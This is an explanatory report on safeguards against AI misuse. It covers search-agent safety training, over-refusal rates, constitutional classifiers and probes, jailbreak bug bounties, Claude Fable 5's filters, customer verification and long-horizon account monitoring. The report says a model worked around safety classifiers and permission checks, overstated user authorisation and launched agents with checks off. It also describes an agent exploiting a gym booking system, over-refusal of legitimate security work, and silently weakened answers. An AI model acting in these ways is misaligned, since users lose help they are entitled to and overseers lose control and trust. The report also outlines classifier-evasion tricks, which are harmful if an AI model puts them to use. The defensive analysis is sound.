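A search agent normally breaks questions into smaller queries, so it can split up a harmful request even if the user never thought to. In *COMPASS*, Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this with two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used 1,732 harmful requests from three public collections, one containing many jailbreaks, and had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers. The table averages the results over the collections and the two models.

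| Setup | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Model without search | 32.5% |
| One search, with the user's request as the query | 52.0% |
| Search agent | 39.7% |
| Search agent with unsafe queries filtered out | 32.0% |
| Search agent with unsafe documents filtered out | 33.8% |
| SafeSearch, an earlier training method | 22.4% |
| COMPASS | 16.3% |

Retrieval made harmful answers more common, and filtering queries or documents brought the rate back to about that of the model without search. This is roughly what one would expect, since these filters control only what the agent retrieves, and an agent whose query is blocked can still answer from memory. Shen and colleagues also found harmful answers after searches in which every query looked safe. A filter on the final answer might have caught some of these, but the comparison did not include one.

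COMPASS instead trains the agent at the points where its work starts to go wrong:

1. Starting from a harmful request, Qwen2.5-7B proposes several possible next steps, such as a search query or a summary of what it has found. Each leads to further steps, forming a tree.
2. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, gives each step a value *Q* between 0 and 1, which is high if the step looks innocent but is likely to lead to a harmful answer. The software chooses which branch to explore by the largest value of *Q* + λ√(ln *N* / *n*), where *N* counts visits to the parent step, *n* counts visits to this branch, and λ sets the weight on neglected branches.
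3. In runs that end in a harmful answer, the software picks out the first risky step, the risky steps after it and the answer itself. It also takes risky steps from attacks that failed.
4. The model rewrites each of these steps more safely, which gives a good and a bad continuation from the same point.
5. The researchers fine-tune the agent on examples of good search behaviour, then apply DPO to the pairs.

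Training on the good examples alone also lowered the harmful rate, but the agent became worse at ordinary questions. DPO on final answers alone did less to stop risky steps before the answer. The full method used 2,000 harmful requests and 8,000 ordinary questions, while SafeSearch used about 91,000 training examples. Accuracy on ordinary questions rose from 28.4 to 35.3 percent for Qwen and from 30.1 to 34.1 percent for Llama.

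Some of the gain in safety probably came from searching less. On one collection of harmful requests, the average number of steps fell from 4.99 to 2.58. Qwen's largest improvement, from 86.8 to 23.2 percent harmful answers, was on the jailbreak collection, which came from the same source as the harmful training requests. Its harmful rate also fell on the two collections that were new to it, from 37.3 to 14.1 percent and from 32.3 to 16.6 percent, so the training did generalise. But both models were small and searched a fixed local collection of documents. An agent on the live web would encounter far more varied material, and a 16.3 percent failure rate would still be high for a product.

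### Refusing legitimate work

A model that refused everything would score perfectly on malicious requests, so developers also count refusals of permitted requests. These refusals have become rare in ordinary conversation. Mythos 5.1 refused none of 300 harmless questions about elections and none of a set about nutrition and eating disorders. In security work, where legitimate and criminal requests look alike, Mythos 5.1 failed to help with 1.6 percent of permitted requests and Sonnet 5 with 3.1 percent. Anthropic says Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses legitimate ones more often.

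When most users are honest, even a low rate of failure on legitimate requests adds up. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 security requests are malicious (an invented figure) and that the rates from the table apply. Mythos 5.1 would refuse about 90 malicious requests and fail to help with about 158 legitimate ones. Opus 5 would refuse about 84 and fail to help with about 30. Mythos 5.1 would therefore stop six or seven more malicious requests than Opus 5 but fail to help with almost 130 more legitimate ones. The real number of such failures is probably lower, since Anthropic chose sensitive prompts for the test and everyday programming requests rarely look suspicious. The trade may be worthwhile when the potential harm is severe, as with malware that could shut down a hospital, but hardly for a simple script that overloads a website.

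Anthropic acknowledges that the external classifiers used with Fable 5.1 in production also block some harmless uses because it chose a wide safety margin for a model with strong hacking skills.

### Training an agent to accept failure

Refusal training mostly concerns what the user asks for. The agent that broke into the gym's booking system was right to accept a harmless request to book a class, but it should have stopped when it had no permitted way left to do so. This kind of restraint needs separate training, because rewarding a model for finishing tasks may also teach it to get around obstacles.

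Current models sometimes exceed what they are authorised to do. In Anthropic's own use of Mythos 5.1, monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it launched further agents with permission checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01 percent of the monitored completions, and the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, reported a more serious failure in September. OpenAI withheld the next Astra model because it did not stay within the scope of its tasks.

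A model that refuses malicious requests less often than others can still be more restrained in its actions. Opus 5.5 had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests, yet Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it has been given. Developers therefore have to test for both refusal and restraint. The OpenAI card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, includes tests of whether the model respects warnings and automatic reviews, and whether it declines to exploit a planted weakness while working on a difficult hacking problem.

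*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) describes a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for Microsoft's own models, which ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown, and it must fail a task rather than work around the rules to complete it. In the gym case, the agent would have had to tell its user that it could not book the class.

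Applying the rule is easier than judging whether a user means harm, because the agent needs to know only that a limit exists. But someone must first have set that limit. The gym had presumably not forbidden agents to exploit a flaw it didn't know about, so a model would still have to recognise that the booking system was never meant to work that way. An agent would also have to distinguish prohibitions from ordinary obstacles, such as a broken link or a mistyped password, because stopping at every obstacle would make it much less useful. Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training, but plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

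## Classifiers that screen requests, answers and sessions

Refusal training misses some harmful requests, and retraining a large model for every miss would be slow. Providers of the strongest models therefore run a separate classifier that scores how likely text is to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the provider's software stops the answer or sends the request to a weaker model. The provider can retrain the classifier without changing the main model, and an attacker has to get past both.

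### What a classifier can read

A classifier that reads only the request can stop a harmful answer before the main model starts writing it, but it has to rely on wording that the attacker controls. A classifier that reads the answer has better evidence, because instructions for making a poison must include the actual steps to be useful, however the user asked for them. But users expect to see an answer while the model is still generating it, so this classifier has to decide before most of the text exists.

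Probes work from the main model's activations instead of the text. The main model computes these activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. But it requires access to the model's internals, which a business that rents the model from a provider doesn't normally have.

A classifier gets the most information about an agent from the whole session, including the tool calls and their results, because a harmful project split into harmless-looking steps shows only in the sequence. But a session can be as long as a book, so screening it takes a lot of compute. Sessions are also hard to judge because security engineers scan networks and take malware apart as part of their ordinary work. Some attackers spread their work over many sessions, which a provider can detect only from stored records. Partly for this reason, Anthropic now keeps traffic on its strongest models for 30 days.

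Classifiers can also screen the reasoning a model writes before it acts. But these monitors are becoming less dependable because recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, as AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

### Training a classifier from written rules

A classifier needs many labelled examples, and collecting real requests for help with chemical weapons would be slow and unpleasant. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic had language models write the examples instead (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025).

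They started from a "constitution" of plain-language rules with two lists, one harmful and one harmless. This is separate from the constitution that describes how Claude should behave. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The harmless list includes common medications, the properties of household chemicals and high-school chemistry. The harmless list was essential for avoiding needless refusals, presumably because it produces training examples that are closely related to the forbidden subject but harmless.

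A helpful-only model then wrote requests for every category on both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers. The team expanded this set by translating the examples, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and had a model generate new attacks. The team also added harmless requests from contractors, then fine-tuned language models on the whole set. A developer can cover a new danger by editing the rules and generating new examples.

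The finished system has one classifier for the request and another for the answer. After each token, the answer classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. In simplified form, its training minimises

Σ over *t* of −log *p*(correct label | first *t* tokens),

where the label describes the whole answer. An opening such as "First, put on gloves" can begin either a harmful or a harmless answer, so the best possible score there is a middling one. The score should rise only when dangerous details start to appear. The software stops the answer at the first token whose score passes the threshold, and a single false spike is enough to cut off a harmless answer.

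### What attackers got past the first version

Sharma and colleagues were mainly concerned about universal jailbreaks, where a single strategy gets a model to give detailed answers to nearly every harmful question in a field. One such answer is of little use to a novice, because making a weapon takes many steps and a novice can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

They tested a prototype through a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total on the task and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Each had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the 113 reports they submitted had answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. When the team required full detail, the most successful participant got answers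 to six questions across all their reports.

This prototype was far too strict to sell because it refused about 44 percent of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues then built a second version with smaller classifiers, a longer list of harmless subjects and rules that covered only chemical weapons. On jailbreaks that differed from those in its training data, the protected model blocked 95 percent of attempts, compared with 14 percent for the same model without classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The classifiers added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model.

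These results come from different systems, though people often quote them together. People spent thousands of hours attacking a version that could not be deployed. The deployable version was tested only with automated attacks, on a narrower subject. Because a stricter threshold makes any filter harder to beat, the bounty result alone is little evidence of how well a product would resist attack.

A smaller comparison measured each part's contribution on a random sample of the participants' prompts. Attacks succeeded about 16 percent of the time against a model with no safety training and 14 percent against one trained to refuse. Adding the request classifier cut the rate to 2 percent, and adding the answer classifier cut it to 0.5 percent. Refusal training made little difference because the participants had written these prompts to get past a trained model.

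The bounty also exposed a software fault outside the classifier. One report looked like a universal jailbreak, but the team found that its software sometimes let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

### A cheap check on everything, a costly check on a little

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two general ways around the 2025 design. An attacker could scatter a harmful request through a long, innocent-looking text and have the model reassemble it, or have the model answer in agreed code words that a classifier reading only the answer can't interpret. Such tricks also make the main model less accurate. On a test of hard science questions, one trick cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2 percent to 49 percent, and another cut it to 32.3 percent. The researchers worried about this difference because it implies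 that a patient attacker could find a trick that reduces accuracy less.

Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It needs 50 percent more computing power than the 2025 design. To reduce this, they first put a classifier about a third the size in front of it and sent only suspicious exchanges, around 10 percent of traffic, to the larger one. A false alarm from the small classifier only leads to a second check, so they could set it to flag generously. However, it still had to read every exchange and accounted for about 77 percent of the remaining computation.

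A probe can replace it. For each token, the probe calculates

*p*(harmful) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *h* is the list of activations from all the layers, *w* and *b* are learned numbers, and σ turns the result into a probability. For a model with 27 billion parameters, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

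Two changes to the training made the probe much better. The first averages the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, so one odd word can't trigger a block. The second puts most weight on the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful, so a harmless opening to a harmful answer can keep its low score. The 2025 training method would have penalised that low score.

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to an exchange classifier. The software then combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. The pair works well because their mistakes overlap less than those of two text classifiers. Correlated mistakes weaken a two-stage filter applied to training data, and reading activations seems to partly avoid them.

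| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious breaches found, and attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

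A serious breach here means an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The three newer systems together had 8 serious breaches in about 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate of the older design. That is too few breaches to rank the newer systems. Even if the probe system were as easy to break as the two-stage system above it in the table, it would have had at most one breach in 198,000 attempts about half the time.

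The saving in computing power is the most solid result. The improvement in refusals is less clear. The headline comparison is 0.05 percent against 0.38 percent in 2025, but when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, it refused only 0.073 percent of traffic, so most of the fall came before they added any of the new ideas. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two-stage one, and the probe on its own flagged more harmless science questions than the text classifiers did.

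No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. The two-stage system had passed the same test, but experts working outside the bounty later used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks for it. A bounty that finds no universal jailbreak therefore shows roughly how much work an attack takes for the people who took part, and more skilled attackers may need less.

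### An open guard model for comparison

Businesses that can't train their own classifiers often use an open guard model, a classifier whose weights anyone can download. Llama Guard works from a list of harm categories learned in training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 in versions with 20 and 120 billion parameters, instead takes a plain-language policy written by the business as input, along with the text to be judged. It reasons about the policy before giving a verdict. An online shop and a hospital can use the same weights with different rules, and either can change its rules in an afternoon.

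Constitutional Classifiers put their rules into the training data, so the rules take longer to change but each check is cheaper. Sharma and colleagues found that their trained classifiers blocked more attacks, refused fewer real conversations and cost less to run than Claude 3.5 Sonnet following instructions in a prompt. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard specifically to follow policies, so it may do better than a prompted chat model, but it still has to generate reasoning for every item it judges. OpenAI recommends running small, fast classifiers first and using the reasoning model only on what they flag, which is similar to Anthropic's two-stage design.

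An open guard model also helps attackers, who can download the same model and try thousands of rewordings in private until one passes. They can attack Anthropic's classifiers only through the company's service, where repeated flags may draw attention.

### How small errors add up in a long task

A chatbot's classifier might make one or two decisions per conversation, but an agent that writes software for an afternoon can trigger hundreds.

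Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless steps and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless session of *n* checks is then 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ, or about 33 percent for 400 checks.

| False positives per check | 10 checks | 100 checks | 400 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 33% |
| 0.4% | 3.9% | 33% | 80% |

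A classifier must wrongly flag no more than about one check in 40,000 to interrupt only 1 percent of harmless sessions with 400 checks each. An error rate that is excellent for a chatbot can therefore be too high for a long-running agent.

In practice, a classifier's errors cluster on certain users instead of occurring independently. A classifier that is triggered by the vocabulary of network administration will flag a network administrator repeatedly and a novelist hardly ever. For a given average error rate, this clustering means that fewer sessions have any false alarms, but the affected users can barely work. Averages over all users and tests on general traffic both hide this problem.

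Needing many answers can also work against an attacker. Sharma and colleagues described a simple model in which making a weapon takes a series of steps and the attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each, roughly the rate their best participant achieved. If partial answers were useless, an attacker who needed ten detailed answers would get all ten only 0.6 percent of the time. This figure probably overstates the protection, because real attackers can retry a failed step or look for the answer elsewhere.

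Providers can make false alarms less disruptive by sending flagged requests to a weaker model, so the task continues. Anthropic did this on a large scale with Claude Fable 5.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted for approved users. Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5 percent of sessions.

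Anthropic designed the filters to be broad. The cybersecurity classifiers covered offensive work in general, not just writing exploits, and most requests about biology or chemistry went to Opus. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, called the settings "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

An external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Another outside tester found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. AISI's result is more informative about a determined attacker, because publicly known techniques are the easiest for a developer to train against and agents mostly work over many steps. Anthropic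 wrote that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. It aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect them before anyone used them widely.

Outside tests showed that fallbacks were much more common in some subjects than in others. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 handed about 8 percent of the tasks in a general index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, to a fallback model. Most of those tasks were science questions. Vals AI, another tester, reported refusals on nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions. Both figures are compatible with fallbacks in fewer than 5 percent of sessions overall, since most people don't use Claude for either subject.

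### A hidden restriction and its reversal

Fable 5 had one more restriction, which the launch announcement did not list among the areas the classifiers covered. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that a paragraph in the 319-page system card described it. When the system detected cutting-edge AI development, such as software for training large models, it weakened Claude's answers without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

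AI researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it strengthened the argument that safety talk serves to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for the same research it was hindering elsewhere.

By June 10, the company had said it would make this safeguard visible, like the others. A spokesperson apologised for "the wrong tradeoff", but the restriction stayed in place.

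Hiding a block has a security advantage, because attackers who can't tell which attempts were blocked can't easily learn which rewording works. Sharma and colleagues considered their bounty a harder test than real life partly because participants could tell which attempts were blocked. But a hidden block harms honest users more than a visible one, since they may build an experiment on a weakened answer that they would have discounted or replaced with another model's if they had seen a notice. Even though hidden blocks affected only 0.03 percent of traffic, every user working on AI had to wonder whether a bad answer was deliberate.

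### Suspension and return

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on both models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had gotten Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The order barred access by foreign nationals, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality on the spot, so it suspended both models for everyone.

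The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in the Amazon report in over 99 percent of cases. That figure covers only this technique, on which the company had specifically trained the classifier, and doesn't measure how well it handles unreported attacks. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

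The company also disputed how serious the bypass was. In its tests, much weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and even its small Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the one demonstration. It said the bypass entered the "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway. If the margin is wide, an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still reaches nothing dangerous.

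On this account, the new classifier added little security, because attackers could get what it blocked from other models. It also flagged harmless requests more often in routine coding and debugging. The change may still have been worthwhile as a condition of getting the model back, but in that case the benefit was mostly political.

Part of the trouble was the lack of an agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria: how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of task it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the June bypass would score low on the first criterion.

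### Narrower filters from August to November

In August, Anthropic loosened the biology filter. It had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, with advice from outside experts, and then generated new training data and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's own tests, biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85 percent across its products. After the change, questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology mostly reached Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, by then Opus 5.

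The next model, Fable 5.1, followed in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the cybersecurity safeguards intervened around 60 percent less often in an average Claude Code session. Some of this fall came from Anthropic's decision to allow searches for software vulnerabilities, which it had previously blocked, so the figure doesn't measure how much better the classifier became at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Requests to write exploits, test a network by attacking it or scan compiled programs for flaws still went to Opus models.

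In the same announcement, the 85 percent figure applies to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, whereas in the August post it applied to all biology-related fallbacks. The narrower reading fits better with the fact that professional biologists' requests mostly stayed blocked.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, so the difference between their scores is an unusually direct measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) attributes the 5.1-point gap to cybersecurity safeguards that fired on tasks unrelated to security. He adds that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests ran on the fallback model, Opus. If so, the classifiers kept attackers away from the stronger model,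 and the remaining risk was what attackers could do with Opus.

Fable 5.2, released on November 9, still has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, so dual-use work in these fields remains restricted for the general public half a year after the first launch. Anthropic has expanded the programmes through which organisations can apply for Mythos instead.

### Blocked research and the case for wide filters

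Many users found the filters absurd. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes harmless requests that set them off, sessions that stopped mid-task, and a running joke that the model wouldn't explain where babies come from. Goldman reports that Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". Behnam Neyshabur, who had left the company, argued that withholding such abilities slows research on diseases like cancer and Alzheimer's.

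Anthropic replies that harmful and beneficial biology can look the same. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. The company found in tests that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they couldn't find elsewhere. The precise filters were unfinished, so it could either release the model with broad ones or delay it for weeks or months.

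That choice is easy to defend as a temporary measure. A biologist whose request went to Opus 4.8 in June still got an answer from the company's next-best model, and so mostly missed out on an improvement. Historians and programmers got the new model sooner. The argument is weaker for agents, because an interruption can waste the work that came before it. In Anthropic's own test of computer use, Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task in which a safeguard intervened.

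The August update also shows that the users were largely right about the everyday cases. Rewriting the rules removed about 85 percent of the fallbacks within two months, so most of the requests had been blocked because the first rules were crude, as Anthropic had said, and not because the requests were hard to tell from dangerous ones.

A better classifier alone can't resolve the requests that remain blocked, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker could send the same question word for word. The classifier would have to block both or answer both unless the provider also knew who was asking.

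It is harder to judge how much safety Anthropic gave up by narrowing the filters. The company says it verified that the new biology classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research. Its announcement gives a percentage for the fallbacks removed, but not for the harmful requests that the old and new versions miss.

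## Deciding who gets which capabilities, and watching use over time

An honest researcher and an attacker can send identical requests, so a provider must know who is asking to treat them differently. Providers of the strongest models now verify the identity and work of certain customers and loosen the safeguards on their accounts. They also keep records of account activity, because weeks of requests can reveal a purpose that no single message shows.

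### One model with two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos share the same weights. Anyone can use Fable, while only vetted customers can use Mythos, which runs with some of Fable's safeguards loosened. Anthropic's software applies safeguards according to what each customer has been approved for.

In April 2026, under Project Glasswing, Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of vetted companies that defend networks or maintain critical software. It later added about 150 organisations. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the company explained that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. In June, it decided that Fable 5's classifiers were good enough to allow one.

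Approval in one field does not carry over to another. At the June launch, Anthropic lifted only the cybersecurity safeguards for its Glasswing partners, and planned to lift only the biology and chemistry safeguards for selected biologists. A bank's security team therefore gets no extra help with virology, which limits the damage if an approval was a mistake.

The scores in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* give some idea of what vetted users gain. On CyScenarioBench, a hacking test, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3 percent, compared with 67.6 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. The gap was much smaller on a protein-design test, where Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 percent and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6 percent. An approved biologist probably benefits more from having fewer filters than from the stronger model.

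Selling one model in two forms is cheap, but every Fable account still runs on the fully capable model, so a good enough jailbreak could unlock its full capability. Removable knowledge modules would avoid this if they worked at full scale.

### What Anthropic checks

Since October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers, all of which include Mythos.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
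|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

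An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work.

Red Team Access requires more evidence. An established testing firm needs one credential in its own name, such as a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued software flaw. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent test report, contract or client reference. A company's in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for Specialized Access.

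Applicants must also attest that they protect their accounts, since a thief with a tester's login would face the same reduced safeguards as the tester. Defense Access requires multi-factor login and replacing API keys (the passwords that software uses) at least every seven days. From December 15, Anthropic will no longer accept long-lived keys. Red Team applicants also need background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic.

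Some activities remain forbidden in every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. The classifiers still block some permitted work by mistake.

These checks can confirm that an applicant is a real security professional with a plausible need, but not how that person will later use the access. Anthropic largely has to take an applicant's word that each test is authorised. A dishonest tester with good references would probably pass, but Anthropic would have a verified name for the account, which should deter some people and would help an investigation.

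Anthropic runs a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. The program loosens the safeguards that interfere with professional research and development in the life sciences and leaves the others in place. OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program is open only to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers an institution's biosafety and security controls, among other things, before granting access.

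### OpenAI's trusted access for cybersecurity

In April 2026, OpenAI began to rely less on restricting what its models would do and more on verifying who was using them, according to Axios (*OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026). It planned to give access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

OpenAI now calls this programme Daybreak and divides it into two levels. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red is for authorised security assessments and controlled research into vulnerabilities. Blue reduces refusals on several models, including GPT-6 Sol, but customers need Red to reduce them on GPT-6.2 Astra. Red also gives access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model, but GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval.

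Individuals can apply only for Blue. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, they go through a government ID check and a "know your customer" identity check like those banks use. They also need a physical security key to log in. OpenAI gave existing users until October 1 to comply, according to its *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*.

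Anthropic can approve a lone researcher to use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work, but OpenAI normally keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra for anyone without an approved organisation.

Daybreak is off by default even after approval. An administrator enables it for particular people or projects, and in OpenAI's coding app the user then switches it on for a request. An agent that handles invoices at the same company can keep its ordinary safeguards, so an attacker who takes control of it through a malicious email doesn't also gain access to a more permissive model.

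### Misuse spread over many requests

Someone who divides a fraud into innocent-looking questions can also spread them over several days or accounts. Each question may be only slightly more typical of an attacker than of an honest user, which is too little evidence to justify a block, but all of them together can be strong evidence.

Suppose that one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and that each request on it is of a kind that attackers send 1.5 times as often as honest users (both figures are invented). If the requests are independent, then after *n* of them

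odds that the account is an attacker's = (1 / 99,999) × 1.5ⁿ.

A single request barely changes the probability that an account belongs to an attacker. After 20 requests the probability is about 3 percent, and after 30 it is about 66 percent. If the attacker spreads the same 30 requests evenly over ten accounts, the probability for each account stays near 1 in 30,000. The provider then has to link the accounts, for example through shared payment details, network addresses or near-identical prompts.

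In practice, requests from the same account are correlated. A penetration tester sends suspicious-looking requests all day, so counting each one as independent evidence would flag many honest professionals. Verification helps because it gives the provider a reason to expect such requests from certain accounts.

In December 2024, Anthropic described one way of finding linked accounts. In its Clio system, a model summarises conversations and software groups similar ones, so that analysts can look for odd patterns. Clio found a network of accounts using similar prompts to write spam for search engines. Coordinating many accounts in this way broke the rules, even though none of the individual conversations did.

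Distillation also depends on scale. Anthropic reports that distillers often use thousands of fake accounts. A single request for help with a math problem looks the same whether it comes from a student or a distiller.

Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, shows how long detection and response can take. Anthropic wrote that it noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about thirty targets, with the model doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. At the peak, the attackers' software made thousands of requests, often several per second. That pace, too fast for a human typing, was a warning sign that checking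 each message in isolation would have missed.

Monitoring cut the campaign short, but by then the attackers had already broken into a small number of the targets. The ten days also don't include whatever time the attackers had before Anthropic noticed them. Agents now work faster and for longer than they did in 2025, so attackers could do more damage during a ten-day response.

### Thirty days of records

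An investigation like this needs stored traffic. Some businesses have contracts for zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts and answers. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic to its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, even for these businesses and for traffic sent through other companies' cloud services. It said the records would help it find new jailbreaks, attacks spread over many requests, and false positives.

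Keeping records for thirty days would comfortably cover the ten-day investigation of 2025. But if an attacker works slowly, the records of the first steps could be deleted before the last steps look suspicious.

Many customers objected to the rule, and in September Anthropic announced an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer stores the data in its own cloud account, Anthropic's automated monitoring runs on it there, and by default the customer's staff do any human review. This keeps confidential text away from Anthropic's employees but probably makes it harder to connect suspicious activity at one customer with activity at another.

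While the new system is rolling out, Anthropic lets eligible members of the cyber programme who already have zero data retention keep that arrangement for Mythos 5.2. Some customers therefore have both reduced safeguards and no stored record of their use, and for them Anthropic relies more on its vetting.

### Privacy, exclusion and power

Stored prompts can contain trade secrets or patients' details, and a thief might steal them or a court might order their disclosure. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* raises the possibility of government access, because the retention rule arrived at about the same time as a White House order on sharing new models with the government before release. This is weak evidence, since the order set up a voluntary framework for sharing models, not customers' conversations. Anthropic says it doesn't train on the retained data, logs every time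 a person looks at it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. Customers still have to trust the company to do this, so storage under their own control is better.

Independent researchers complain because they can't get Red Team Access on their own, however skilled they are, and so can't use Mythos to develop exploits. Researchers abroad have had even less access. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September, it made the model available only to a set of US organisations.

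Part of Anthropic's reply is that defenders can benefit without using the model directly. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes integrating Mythos into existing security tools. Such integration may help a hospital with a small security team, but it does little for someone who wants to study the model itself.

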